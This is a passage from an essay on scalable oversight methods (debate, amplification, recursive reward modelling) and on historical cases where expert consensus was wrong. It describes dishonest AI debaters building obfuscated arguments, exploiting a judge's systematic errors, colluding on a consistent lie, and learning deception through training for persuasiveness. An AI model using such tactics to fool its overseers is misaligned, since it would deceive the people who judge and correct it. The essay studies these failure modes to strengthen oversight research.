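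The AI can split the smaller questions too. If every question splits into four, five levels of splitting produce 1,024 small questions, but nobody has to combine more than four answers at a time. To save human time, developers can train one model to write sub-questions as the person would and another to combine the answers. Ought, the organisation Stuhlmüller founded, studied the splitting itself, which it called factored cognition. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition as breaking a difficult task into parts, each of which a person can solve in a manageable time.

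A person still has to make judgements at every level. If nobody asks whether the local mosquitoes resist the insecticide in the nets, the recommendation won't account for it, however accurate the other answers are. Some of the smallest questions will still be hard, such as whether a trial in one country is good evidence about another. The donor also has to combine the answers, perhaps weighing a large benefit with weak evidence against a smaller benefit with strong evidence. If the models learn a mistake in any of these judgements from the person, they will repeat it whenever the same kind of question comes up.

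Debate needs less from the person here, because training rewards Bob for finding the question that nobody asked. Irving and colleagues also point out that debate can be shorter. To find the best of 1,024 vacation destinations by comparing them in pairs, amplification needs ten levels of questions. In a debate, Alice names one destination and Bob names a better one if he can, so the judge needs to make only one comparison. In theory, the two methods can solve the same class of problems, and training Alice's opponent to write the sub-questions would make amplification very similar to debate.

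Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and others also proposed in 2018, leaves the overall verdict to the person but gives them trained AI assistants. For the donor's question, one assistant might check the arithmetic in a long report, another might search for studies it left out, and a third might summarise the trials. Developers train each assistant on human approval of its work on that easier task. They then use the person's assisted verdicts on whole reports to train a more capable AI, which can become an assistant for harder work. The person must still decide how much each assistant's findings matter. If people can't tell a thorough search for missing studies from a superficial one, the assistant may learn to do superficial searches, and later verdicts will depend on them.

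### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, and had to change the rules several times. For example, dishonest debaters would make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the AI when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its explanation to fit.

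They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong.

In the prime-counting debate, Bob might know from a reliable formula that there are 172 primes below 1,024 but be unable to count the primes in any smaller range. He would then know that Alice's total is wrong, but he would have to guess in each round which half to dispute. If his guesses are no better than coin tosses, he reaches the error 1 time in 1,024, the same as if he checked one number at random.

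An honest argument would look almost the same to the judge. Alice would say, correctly, that every step is right, and a dishonest Bob would insist that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest argument has only one wrong step out of 1,024, so the judge would have to check 922 steps at random to have a 90% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. Mathematical tests can show that it is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can choose a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, and so has no prime factors at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could factor the number, which is extremely hard. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater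 could probably explain that one argument is much easier to check than the other. They were more worried by the physics problems in their experiments because, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every problem that the judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

A debater needs little knowledge to construct a misleading argument for a false answer. The debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater argues for the claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats this many times. Some of the claims will be false, but the debater doesn't need to know which.

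The underlying difficulty is that experts know things they can't spell out. A physicist with long experience of similar problems may have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer but be unable to write an argument in which a layperson can check every step. AI systems may have the same difficulty. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, reasoning that is short in a form an AI can judge may be too long for the AI to ever write out in a form people can judge.

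Barnes and Christiano conclude that people should trust a large argument only if the debaters could find a flaw by searching the argument at random, or if it would survive a few flaws. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument, and that amplification has the same limit. Irving considers later experiments too underpowered to detect the problem.

### Debaters with limited computing power

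The 2018 theorem allowed both agents unlimited computing power, so it didn't account for how hard a flaw might be to find. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest agent needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest agent that can use exponentially many. For a question of length 50, a polynomial count such as the length cubed is 125,000 steps, while an exponential count such as 2 to the power of 50 is about a quadrillion.

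Their protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, which the halving method handles badly. If Alice describes ten coin tosses and reports heads each time, no single toss looks suspicious, but ten heads in a row has a probability of only 1 in 1,024. A dishonest agent could choose results this way to make a very unlikely outcome look typical.

Doubly-efficient debate still requires an argument that people could check and that the honest agent has enough compute to produce. A polynomial number of steps can be far too many in practice, and an AI whose confidence comes from patterns in data may have no such argument.

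Brown-Cohen and others proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to mitigate obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability and no longer has to say which is false. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and the debate continues on that claim.

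An argument might have 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong, without either agent knowing which. Bob can give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. If these chances are independent, the probability that all the steps are right is only 36%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion. Alice gains nothing on average by challenging one of Bob's estimates, since about 99.9% of the steps are right. She can therefore no longer win by hiding an error that she can't find herself.

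However, small errors in Bob's estimates can make an honest Alice's argument look weak. If all 1,024 steps are right but Bob gives each a 99.9% chance of being right, each estimate is only a tenth of a percentage point too low. No human judge could reliably detect that difference, but it reduces confidence in a sound argument to 36%. Barnes and Christiano found a similar problem in their honest physics arguments, where the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim to favour the honest side.

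The honest agent therefore needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion survives small errors in the probabilities. Irving requires this, and also that the first player know how to answer the claims correctly. An argument can be stable if it rests on many independent pieces of evidence, but a long chain in which every step must hold usually isn't. Prover–estimator debate makes it harder to win approval for an obfuscated falsehood, but a judge may also have to reject a truth supported only by an unstable argument.

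### How many verdicts a debate needs

Even a working debate method would be of little use if every question took thousands of hours of human attention. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no facts, that a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly.

One of their protocols is even simpler than halving. Alice writes out a whole calculation made of simple logical operations, each with two inputs and one output. Bob either accepts it or points to an operation that she got wrong. If there are 1,024 operations, the judge reads 10 bits to learn where Bob is pointing and 3 more for the two inputs and the output, which makes 13 in total. A calculation with about a million operations would take 23. They prove that the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits for any problem efficient debate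 can solve, so doubling the length of the question adds at most a fixed number of bits. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, no debate protocol can do much better than this.

The result suggests that the number of human verdicts need not limit debate. But it assumes all-powerful agents, so Bob always finds the error, and a judge who reads and applies the rules perfectly. The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard they are to judge. Checking the output of a logical operation and deciding whether a trial in Kenya applies to Peru can each take one bit, but only the first is easy. With so few verdicts, a single mistake can decide the whole debate.

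### Judges with predictable mistakes

If a debate judge is right about 99% of small points and the errors are random, the judge gets the final point wrong about 1% of the time, which a developer may be able to tolerate. But if the errors are systematic, an agent can learn where they are and exploit them.

Alice might present 1,024 correct steps to a judge who would wrongly reject 1% of correct steps, always for the same reasons. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being one the judge would reject, Alice's argument has over a 99.99% chance of containing at least one. Bob only needs to recognise that step and attack it. A dishonest Alice could exploit the opposite error by building her argument on a false step that the judge would accept, so that Bob's correct objection fails. Debate is short because one flaw decides the outcome, but this rule also makes a judge's rare errors matter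 much more.

Irving and colleagues were aware of this danger. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a single line of debate may depend on a premise that both agents know to be true but the judge thinks is false. Irving and colleagues also discuss the worry that training an AI to be convincing trains it to deceive. Rewarding both agents when both seem honest could lead them to agree on a consistent lie. Debate instead relies on each agent's incentive to expose the other's lies, which helps only if the judge believes the agent who is right.

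According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and others (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. Diversity could help by making judges less likely to make the same errors. In Alice's example, if nine judges each wrongly reject 1% of correct steps, independently of one another, the chance that any of her 1,024 steps would fool a majority is about 1 in 80,000. If a shared mistaken belief means that one correct step in 1,000 would fool all nine, the chance is about 64%.

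Irving and colleagues also suggest training judges, giving more weight to those who do well on independent tests, and identifying the questions that people can't judge. The last may be the most useful for open questions, but it requires a way to find judges' errors without already knowing the answers. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting made human juries more accurate, but no method of combining verdicts significantly improved the accuracy of AI juries.

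### Evidence that shares an assumption

Some disputes can't be reduced to one small point. The answer to a question about evidence may depend on ten studies, none of them decisive. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine such evidence when the uncertainties are correlated.

Each of the ten studies might have a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the studies are independent, these ratios multiply, and together the studies favour the claim by 3^10 to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. A judge who started with even odds should then consider the claim 99.998% likely. But if all ten results follow from one shared assumption, so that the other nine studies add nothing to the first, the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability is only 75%. The individual studies may look exactly the same in both cases.

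Real evidence usually lies somewhere in between. For example, after reading the ten studies, a judge might think there is a 10% chance that their shared assumption is false, which would make the studies uninformative about the claim. The claim is nearly certain in the other 90% of cases and has a 50% chance of being true in this 10%, so its overall probability is about 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. More studies with the same assumption would barely change this, while evidence for or against the assumption would change it much more.

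Debate is poorly suited to finding this kind of mistake. Irving and colleagues suggest that agents state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the agent has overstated it. Here Alice can truthfully say that each study favours the claim by 3 to 1, so Bob has nothing to attack in any single study. The error appears only when she multiplies the odds. Bob can attack the multiplication, but the judge then has to decide how much the studies have in common, which may be as hard as the original question. Amplification has the same difficulty when a person has to combine ten answers of "3 to 1".

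Comparing the studies in pairs may not reveal a correlation among them. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group can be correlated even if no two of its members are. For example, if you toss two fair coins and record how each one landed and whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third.

Engineering methods that map how pieces of evidence depend on one another may be useful. Another idea is to have an AI produce a few new pieces of research that capture the findings of a large collection. Developers could score the new pieces by how well another AI, given only those pieces, predicts the conclusions of the originals. People would have fewer results to combine, but a mistake shared across the collection could pass into the new research, because the new pieces would score well for leading to the original conclusions even if those were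 wrong. Asking an AI to select the most important studies would also reduce the work, but people would have to trust its selection.

Bowkis and colleagues also point out that current protocols assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each small question, but experts may still disagree about some of them. Splitting a question remains useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Nobody yet knows how often this is true for the research Bowkis and colleagues have in mind.

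### What remains for the judge

Researchers disagree about whether people can solve such problems for AI systems much more capable than themselves. Irving debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at a conference in August 2026. In gustaf's record of the debate (*Transcript*, 2026), Yudkowsky expects that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align such systems, and Irving signals strong disagreement. Theorems about debate can't settle this by themselves, because they assume a judge who meets the conditions below.

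| Protocol | What the judge decides | What must be true of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Which agent won, often on one small point | Right about that point, even when an agent has chosen it to exploit the judge's errors |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The same | The same; only the agents need less computing power |
| Prover–estimator debate | A small claim to which Bob has given a probability | Accurate enough that the remaining errors don't change the conclusion |
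| Debate with a jury | The same as in debate, by a joint verdict | Jurors don't share the same errors |
| Amplification | How to split questions, answer the smallest and combine the answers | Good at all of these, including noticing what the answers have in common |
| Recursive reward modelling | Whether an answer is good, given the assistants' findings | Able to judge the assistants' work and decide how much it matters |

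## Cases in which expert consensus was wrong

Expert consensus is about the best approval an answer to an open question can get, because many trained people contribute to it over many years and criticise one another's work. Bowkis and colleagues nevertheless argue from the history of science that human judgment of research is often unreliable. They write that whole fields have refused to adopt well-supported ideas or have spent huge effort on unproductive hypotheses. The first error is false rejection, and the second often begins with false approval.

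Expert consensus has been wrong in well-documented cases. But experts have also been right to reject challengers, as they were with cold fusion, so distrusting them can also lead to error.

### The luminiferous aether

By the middle of the 19th century, physicists had strong evidence that light is a wave. Sound waves need air and sea waves need water, so they concluded that light must also travel through something. They called it the luminiferous (light-carrying) aether and supposed that it filled all of space. Bowkis and colleagues cite the aether as an example of bad judgment, writing that physicists widely accepted it "despite the lack of supporting evidence".

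Physicists in the late 1870s thought they had plenty of evidence for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. James Clerk Maxwell set out this evidence in an encyclopaedia article, *Ether*. When a beam of light is split and its halves meet again on a screen, dark bands appear in places that either half would light up alone. Maxwell reasoned that two substances can't destroy each other but two opposite motions can cancel out, so light must be a process going on in a substance. With polarized beams, turning one beam's plane of polarization through a right angle makes the bands disappear, which implied that the vibration runs across the beam, not along it. Maxwell also argued that because light takes time to arrive, its energy has to be somewhere on the way.

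Maxwell also cited an experiment by the French physicist Hippolyte Fizeau, who sent light through flowing water. The light travelled faster with the stream than against it, but it gained less than the full speed of the water. Augustin Fresnel's theory of the aether had predicted this. If a transparent material with refractive index $n$ (the factor by which it slows light) moves at speed $v$, the light in it should gain

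$$v\left(1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\right).$$

Water has a refractive index of about 1.33, so the light gains 44% of the water's speed. Air's index is so close to 1 that the gain is almost zero, and Fizeau found no effect in air.

Work on electricity and magnetism separately supported the medium that physicists had proposed for optics. Maxwell used purely electrical and magnetic measurements to calculate how fast an electromagnetic disturbance should travel. The results agreed with the measured speed of light at least as closely as they agreed with one another, so the same medium now seemed to explain electricity and magnetism as well.

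Maxwell acknowledged the difficulties. He had looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the aether by passing light through prisms in both directions and found none, although Fresnel's theory could also explain that result. Treating the aether as an elastic solid required some highly artificial assumptions. He still concluded that "there can be no doubt" that a material substance fills the space between the stars.

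So Bowkis and colleagues are wrong that supporting evidence was lacking. But the case fits another of their arguments, about pieces of evidence that share an assumption. Interference, polarization, Fizeau's experiment with moving water and the speed of electromagnetic disturbances are good evidence for the wave theory, but they support an aether only if every wave needs a substance to travel through. Physicists had reason to assume this, since every other known wave needed one. More experiments of the same kind would have made them more confident without testing that assumption. Einstein's relativity later gave Fresnel's formula, at such low speeds, without an aether.

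Bowkis and colleagues also simplify how belief in the aether ended, writing that only Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory forced physicists to abandon it. Maxwell had calculated that the Earth's motion would change the time light takes for a round trip by only about one part in a hundred million, too little to measure with the methods of his day. Michelson and Morley built an instrument sensitive enough to detect such a change but found none of that size. According to the American Physical Society, both men considered the experiment a failure and continued to believe in the aether.

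In *Æther and Modernity*, the historian Jaume Navarro (2018) denies that the experiment was a turning point. In *Ether and electrons in relativity theory (1900–1911)*, Walter (2018) finds that when relativity appeared, every electron theorist except Einstein considered the aether essential. Relativity succeeded around 1911, partly because Hermann Minkowski's four-dimensional spacetime gave physicists a substitute for the aether. In the 1920s the physicist Oliver Lodge was still telling British radio audiences that they could hear him because of the aether.

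Hendrik Lorentz, one of the leading physicists of the period, believed in the aether until he died in 1928. *Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* (2026) explains that his theory and Einstein's predict the same result for every possible experiment, so no experiment could have refuted him in Einstein's favor. Physicists preferred Einstein's theory because it was simpler and explained more. *The Rejection of Aether in Physics* finds that writers used to attribute the rejection of the aether to the gradual acceptance of relativity, but switched in the 1990s to crediting the Michelson–Morley experiment.

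The expert consensus on the aether was partly wrong. Physicists were right that light travels as waves and right about most of the mathematics, but wrong that the waves needed a material substance with its own state of rest. The leading alternative, special relativity, was not generally accepted until about 24 years after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887.

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. Much of the evidence was already familiar. The historian Naomi Oreskes notes in *Continental Drift* that mapmakers had seen since the 17th century that the edges of the continents fit together like a jigsaw, and that scientists had found strikingly similar fossils and rock formations on continents now far apart.

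American earth scientists were united against the theory of continental drift. According to Oreskes (1999) in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, some called it "unscientific", while their European colleagues were more receptive. About fifty years later, geologists hailed the theory as a major breakthrough.

Many geologists explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had joined the continents and later sunk. But according to the principle of isostasy, the continents float on denser rock, so a land bridge made of light continental rock shouldn't sink. Oreskes argues in *Plate tectonics* (2011) that the 1920s were ripe for a new theory. The geologist Reginald Daly had complained in 1921 of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building".

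The textbook explanation for the rejection of continental drift, that Wegener had no credible mechanism, is incomplete. The forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent, and geologists were right to reject them. But by about 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed a better mechanism, in which heat makes the rock beneath the crust circulate slowly and carry the continents along, and most American geologists still didn't accept drift.

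Oreskes therefore looks for the cause in how American geologists worked. Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* summarises her argument that accepting Wegener would have meant giving up methods they believed produced results. Many also held John Pratt's version of isostasy, in which mountains stand high because their rock is light. That model doesn't fit continental collisions, which make mountains by thickening the crust. *Historic Dispute* adds uniformitarianism, the principle that geologists could explain the past only through processes they could observe today. Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016) quotes the complaint that geologists would have to forget everything learned in the last 70 years "and start all over again".

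Some of this was reasonable. Uniformitarianism had protected geology from invented catastrophes. It was also fair to demand direct measurements, but nobody could provide them. A continent moving two centimetres a year covers 2,000 kilometres in 100 million years but only two metres in a century, too little for the surveys of the 1920s to detect across an ocean. Pellegrini (2019) compares historians' explanations for the long controversy, citing one based on this difficulty of testing and the missing mechanism, and another based on American chauvinism.

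It was less reasonable to treat doubts about what moved the continents as evidence that they had not moved. Historians often attribute the American rejection of continental drift to a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists in New York. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the papers given there were not strong enough to justify that rejection.

New data settled the question of continental drift in the 1960s. As lava on the sea floor cools, it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time. Surveys found matching magnetic stripes on both sides of the mid-ocean ridges, as expected if new sea floor forms at a ridge and spreads outwards. The instruments that found the stripes did not exist when geologists first rejected drift, so the error may have been hard to correct much earlier, but the American geologists could have left the question open.

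### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

For most of the 20th century, doctors believed that acid caused peptic ulcers, open sores in the stomach or the duodenum (the first part of the intestine). *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, an article in an Australian medical journal, quotes the dictum "no acid — no ulcer". Gastroenterologists and surgeons argued over which drugs and operations reduced acid best, and researchers studied how stress and smoking affected it.

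The treatments seemed to support the theory. Drugs such as cimetidine reduced acid and relieved symptoms, although ulcers often came back when patients stopped taking them. A patient who rated the treatment after a month would have approved of it.

In 1982 two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the physician Barry Marshall, examined stomach samples from 100 patients for a spiral bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. According to the Lasker Foundation, which awards prizes for medical research, the bacterium was present in all patients with duodenal ulcers, 77% of those with stomach ulcers and 55% of those with gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining).

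Only 13 patients had duodenal ulcers, but all of them carried the bacterium, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If they had been no more likely to carry it than patients with gastritis, the probability that all 13 would carry it would have been $0.55^{13}$, or about 1 in 2,400. However, the study could not show whether the bacteria caused the ulcers or moved into tissue that was already damaged. Many people with gastritis also carried the bacteria without having an ulcer.

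Doctors also wrongly objected that nothing could live in stomach acid, which seemed like basic biology. The bacterium makes ammonia, which neutralizes the acid around it, and researchers had reported spiral bacteria in stomachs since the 19th century. Personalities also affected the dispute. Walter Peterson, a former sceptic, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot" and called his opponents the "Acid Mafia".

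Marshall then swallowed the bacteria himself, and his stomach lining became inflamed within about a week. This showed that the bacteria could make a healthy stomach ill, but he didn't develop an ulcer. A double-blind trial in 1985 provided much better evidence, because neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew who had received the treatment and who had received a placebo. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, the trial found that getting rid of the bacteria healed ulcers without relapse.

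Experts were slow to accept the evidence that bacteria cause ulcers. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients in 1994, twelve years after the first study. Vanderbilt University describes the United States as particularly slow to accept the theory.

Doctors approved an incomplete explanation of peptic ulcers and rejected the missing part, the role of bacteria. Acid does matter, and the standard cure combines antibiotics with a drug that reduces acid. It was reasonable to ask for a trial in 1982, but continuing to treat the bacteria as irrelevant after a good trial is much harder to defend.

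### Kempe's proof

Mathematicians have an advantage over geologists and doctors because a proof contains everything needed to check it, but they can still miss an error.

The four-colour theorem states that four colours can colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852, and the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. *The four colour theorem*, from the University of St Andrews, reports that the proof won Kempe great acclaim. An improved version of the proof in 1880 interested Peter Guthrie Tait, a professor in Edinburgh, who wrote two papers on the problem that contained clever ideas and several basic errors.

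Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. Every map has at least one region with five or fewer neighbours. Removing such a region from this smallest map leaves one that needs only four colours. If Kempe could always put the region back and give it one of those four colours, there could be no smallest exception, and therefore no exceptions.

A region with three or fewer neighbours always has one of the four colours free. If a region had more, Kempe freed a colour by swapping two colours in part of the map. For example, he could swap red and green throughout a connected patch of red and green regions. This causes no conflict outside the patch, because no region bordering it is red or green. When the region has four neighbours, there is always a patch that works.

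A region with five neighbours can require two swaps. For example, the neighbours might be, in order, blue, yellow, blue, green and red. Kempe removed one blue by swapping blue and red in the patch containing it, and the other by swapping blue and green in the patch containing that one. Blue should then be free for the region in the middle.

Alfred Kempe's 1879 argument that four colours are enough for any map includes a step that swaps colours in two patches of the map. Either swap works alone, but in 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, showed that doing both can fail. A red region in one patch may border a green region in the other, and both then turn blue, which leaves two neighbouring regions the same colour. Kempe had only checked each swap separately.

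Sipka writes in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* that the flaw in Kempe's proof had escaped the rest of the mathematics community for eleven years. Finding it required no new instruments or data. But it is unclear how many people had checked the proof, and most mathematicians who approved of it may have read it quickly or relied on others.

Kempe's proof was wrongly approved, but its conclusion is true. Wolfgang Haken and Kenneth Appel proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, and according to Theorem of the Day, Kempe's flawed version contained the essence of their argument. Heawood also used part of it to prove that five colours are always enough. Someone who graded only the final answer, "four colours suffice", would have given Kempe full marks. AI training that compares an answer with a known result can likewise reward bad reasoning that reaches the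 right conclusion.

### When the experts were right

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop device. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs deuterium. They reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

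Physicists objected that fusion should also have produced radiation. When two deuterium nuclei fuse in the known way, they release a neutron about half the time. Each fusion yields about $5.8 \times 10^{-13}$ joules on average, so one watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second. That would produce over 800 billion neutrons a second, enough to endanger anyone working beside the device. Fleischmann and Pons had reported millions of times fewer neutrons, and they were unharmed.

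Other laboratories tried to repeat the experiment within weeks, and most found nothing. Georgia Tech withdrew an early confirmation after its researchers discovered that their neutron detector was responding to heat. By November a panel advising the US Department of Energy had concluded that the evidence was not persuasive. A second review in 2004 reached much the same conclusion, and in 2019 a group funded by Google reported that it had found no sign of the effect after several years of work.

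Specialists dismissed both continental drift and, in 1989, cold fusion. In each case, newcomers from another field made a claim that had no known mechanism and would overturn established theory, so the two could have looked alike to an outsider. Drift had a good deal of evidence in its favour but was hard to test directly, while cold fusion made predictions that people could test quickly, and the tests generally failed to confirm them. A judge who looked only at how confidently the experts rejected each idea could not have distinguished the two cases.

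Siding with every challenger would waste money and produce wrong answers. Utah's legislature set aside $5 million for cold fusion research, and the institute it funded closed in 1991. If experts reject 100 challengers and one of them is right, an AI that has learned to distrust experts and sides with all 100 will be wrong about 99 of them.

### What an AI would have learned

As a thought experiment, suppose that someone in each period had trained a capable AI on the verdicts of the leading experts. It would probably have learned these answers:

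| Experts | Answer they would have rewarded | Answer they would have penalized | Error | Time to change most experts' minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists, 1880 | Light travels through a material aether | Light needs no medium | False approval | About 24 years from the 1887 experiment |
| American geologists, 1928 | The continents have not moved | The continents drifted apart | False rejection | About 50 years from Wegener's proposal |
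| Gastroenterologists, 1983 | Excess acid causes ulcers | Bacteria cause most ulcers | Both | About 12 years from the first study |
| Mathematicians, 1885 | Kempe's proof is correct | The proof fails for five neighbours | False approval | 11 years from publication |
| Physicists, late 1989 | There is no good evidence of cold fusion | The Utah device produces fusion | None | Not applicable |

Training on approval would not have caused every wrong answer in the table. An honest AI that had read everything available in 1880 might well have believed in the aether, because the evidence seemed to support it. Training on approval does additional harm when the AI could have recognized that the experts were wrong but learns to give their answer anyway.

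Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem is the clearest example, since an AI could have found the mistake that year. Mathematicians would probably have rejected a bare claim that the proof was wrong, but if the AI had also drawn a map on which Kempe's method colours two neighbouring regions blue, they could have checked it and changed their verdict. A debate would have worked well here if one debater had found the flaw.

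An AI arguing for continental drift in 1928 would have had no such drawing. It could have pointed out that sunken land bridges conflict with isostasy, and that the weakness of the proposed mechanism for drift didn't show that the continents had stayed still. The judges would still have had to weigh fossil evidence against arguments from physics, and their training would have inclined most of them the same way. A jury that included Europeans might have been less certain, so disagreement between groups with different methods could have warned a developer that the question was open.

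In 1983, the best answer to what causes ulcers was that bacteria might, and that someone should run a trial. Whether an AI trained on gastroenterologists' approval would have learned to say so depends on what they rewarded. If they gave credit for proposing a good test, they could have trained a useful AI even while they were wrong about ulcers.

### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can now run part of this thought experiment by training language models only on text written before a certain year. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model with 13 billion weights, trained on English text published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe a smaller model, TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913. Similar models exist in several sizes and languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models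 trained on Polish text from before 1918, and mentions a family called Ranke-4B with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

These models do seem to have a limited view of the future. Luo and colleagues measured how surprising their model found short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A language model gives every text a probability, and the measure converts that probability into bits and divides by the text's length in bytes:

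$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2(\text{probability of the description})}{\text{length in bytes}}.$$

For a description of 100 bytes, an increase of 0.1 means that the model assigns it a probability about 1,000 times lower. TypewriterLM's surprise rose around its cutoff and stayed higher for later events, while an ordinary modern model's stayed roughly flat. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for talkie, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked about the future, describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

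The models are weak substitutes for the experts of their time. The best version of TypewriterLM identified and correctly dated only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% for talkie. On an easy multiple-choice test of school science, where guessing scores about 25%, the basic version of TypewriterLM scored 43% and the basic version of talkie scored 56%. An even smaller model in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), trained on books from 1880 to 1914, imitated the style of the period better than a modern model but wrote less coherently. If such a model gave an answer supporting the aether, it might be repeating common phrases without weighing any evidence.

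Later knowledge also leaks into the training data. Talkie can reproduce some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records that date a journal by its first issue, so much later volumes passed the filter. A model trained on a single modern footnote about plate tectonics could appear to have judged continental drift correctly from older evidence alone.

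Most importantly for the thought experiment, neither project trained its model on the approval of people from the period. Levine and colleagues used a modern AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers. During training, the average rating it gave talkie for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. After this stage, an earlier version of talkie wrote in "listicles", the numbered lists common on today's websites. It had learned some of the judge's preferred style, even though its training text contained almost nothing modern. Levine and colleagues hope to use models trained on old text as judges in future, which would come much closer to rewarding the answers that experts in 1930 would have rewarded.

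Scientific discovery is another possible test. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model with a 1911 training cutoff could discover general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. They propose testing models on inventions made after their cutoffs but report no such discovery. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing current models on research problems that people solved after the models' cutoffs. Judges who had not seen the published solutions would assess the models' answers, and researchers could then compare the judges' approval with those solutions as ground truth.

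### How the errors came to light

Closer checking, new evidence and a new theory corrected the four mistakes, not more approval from the same experts. Heawood found Kempe's error by checking a step that others had accepted. A controlled trial showed that killing bacteria cured ulcers, and magnetic surveys of the sea floor gave geologists evidence that Wegener had lacked. Physicists gave up the aether once they had a theory that did not need it, and they chose that theory partly because it was simpler.

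How these errors were corrected depended on the kind of question. Kempe's error was in a proof, so one careful reader was enough to find it. The effect of antibiotics on ulcers was a question about outcomes, which a trial could settle in a few years. Continental drift depended on evidence that remained inconclusive for half a century, until new instruments produced much more decisive observations. The choice between Lorentz's aether theory and Einstein's theory remained a matter of judgment, because they predict the same observations.

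Wegener and Marshall kept defending answers that most experts disliked. Scientists tolerate some dissent of this kind and occasionally reward it late. Marshall and Warren received the Nobel Prize in 2005, 23 years after their study. Training an AI on immediate approval would have penalized the same answers from the start, and the AI might have stopped giving them before anyone tested them. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer dissenters might be left to correct a shared mistake.

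Famous cases show that a whole field can approve a wrong answer, or reject a right one, for decades. How often this would matter depends on how often experts are wrong. Famous cases can't show that, because people remember them for the mistakes.

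## How often expert judgement fails

Histories of mistaken consensus don't show how often experts are wrong, because they leave out most of the claims that experts approved in the same years and that still stand. Suppose a historian finds 40 reversals of expert opinion in a century. Experts were wrong half the time if they had reached a consensus on 80 questions, but 0.1% of the time if they had reached one on 40,000.

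The list also leaves out mistakes nobody has discovered yet, and right answers whose authors gave up after a rejection and left little trace. To estimate an error rate, someone has to choose verdicts without regard to how they turned out, and then count the mistaken ones.

### Laudan's argument from past theories

Philosophers of science have long disputed what past errors imply. Many believe that successful theories are probably close to the truth, because otherwise, as Hilary Putnam put it, the success of science would be a miracle. Laudan (1981) tests this belief against history in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. He counts a theory as successful if it has worked well, for instance by making predictions that came true and explaining many different things.

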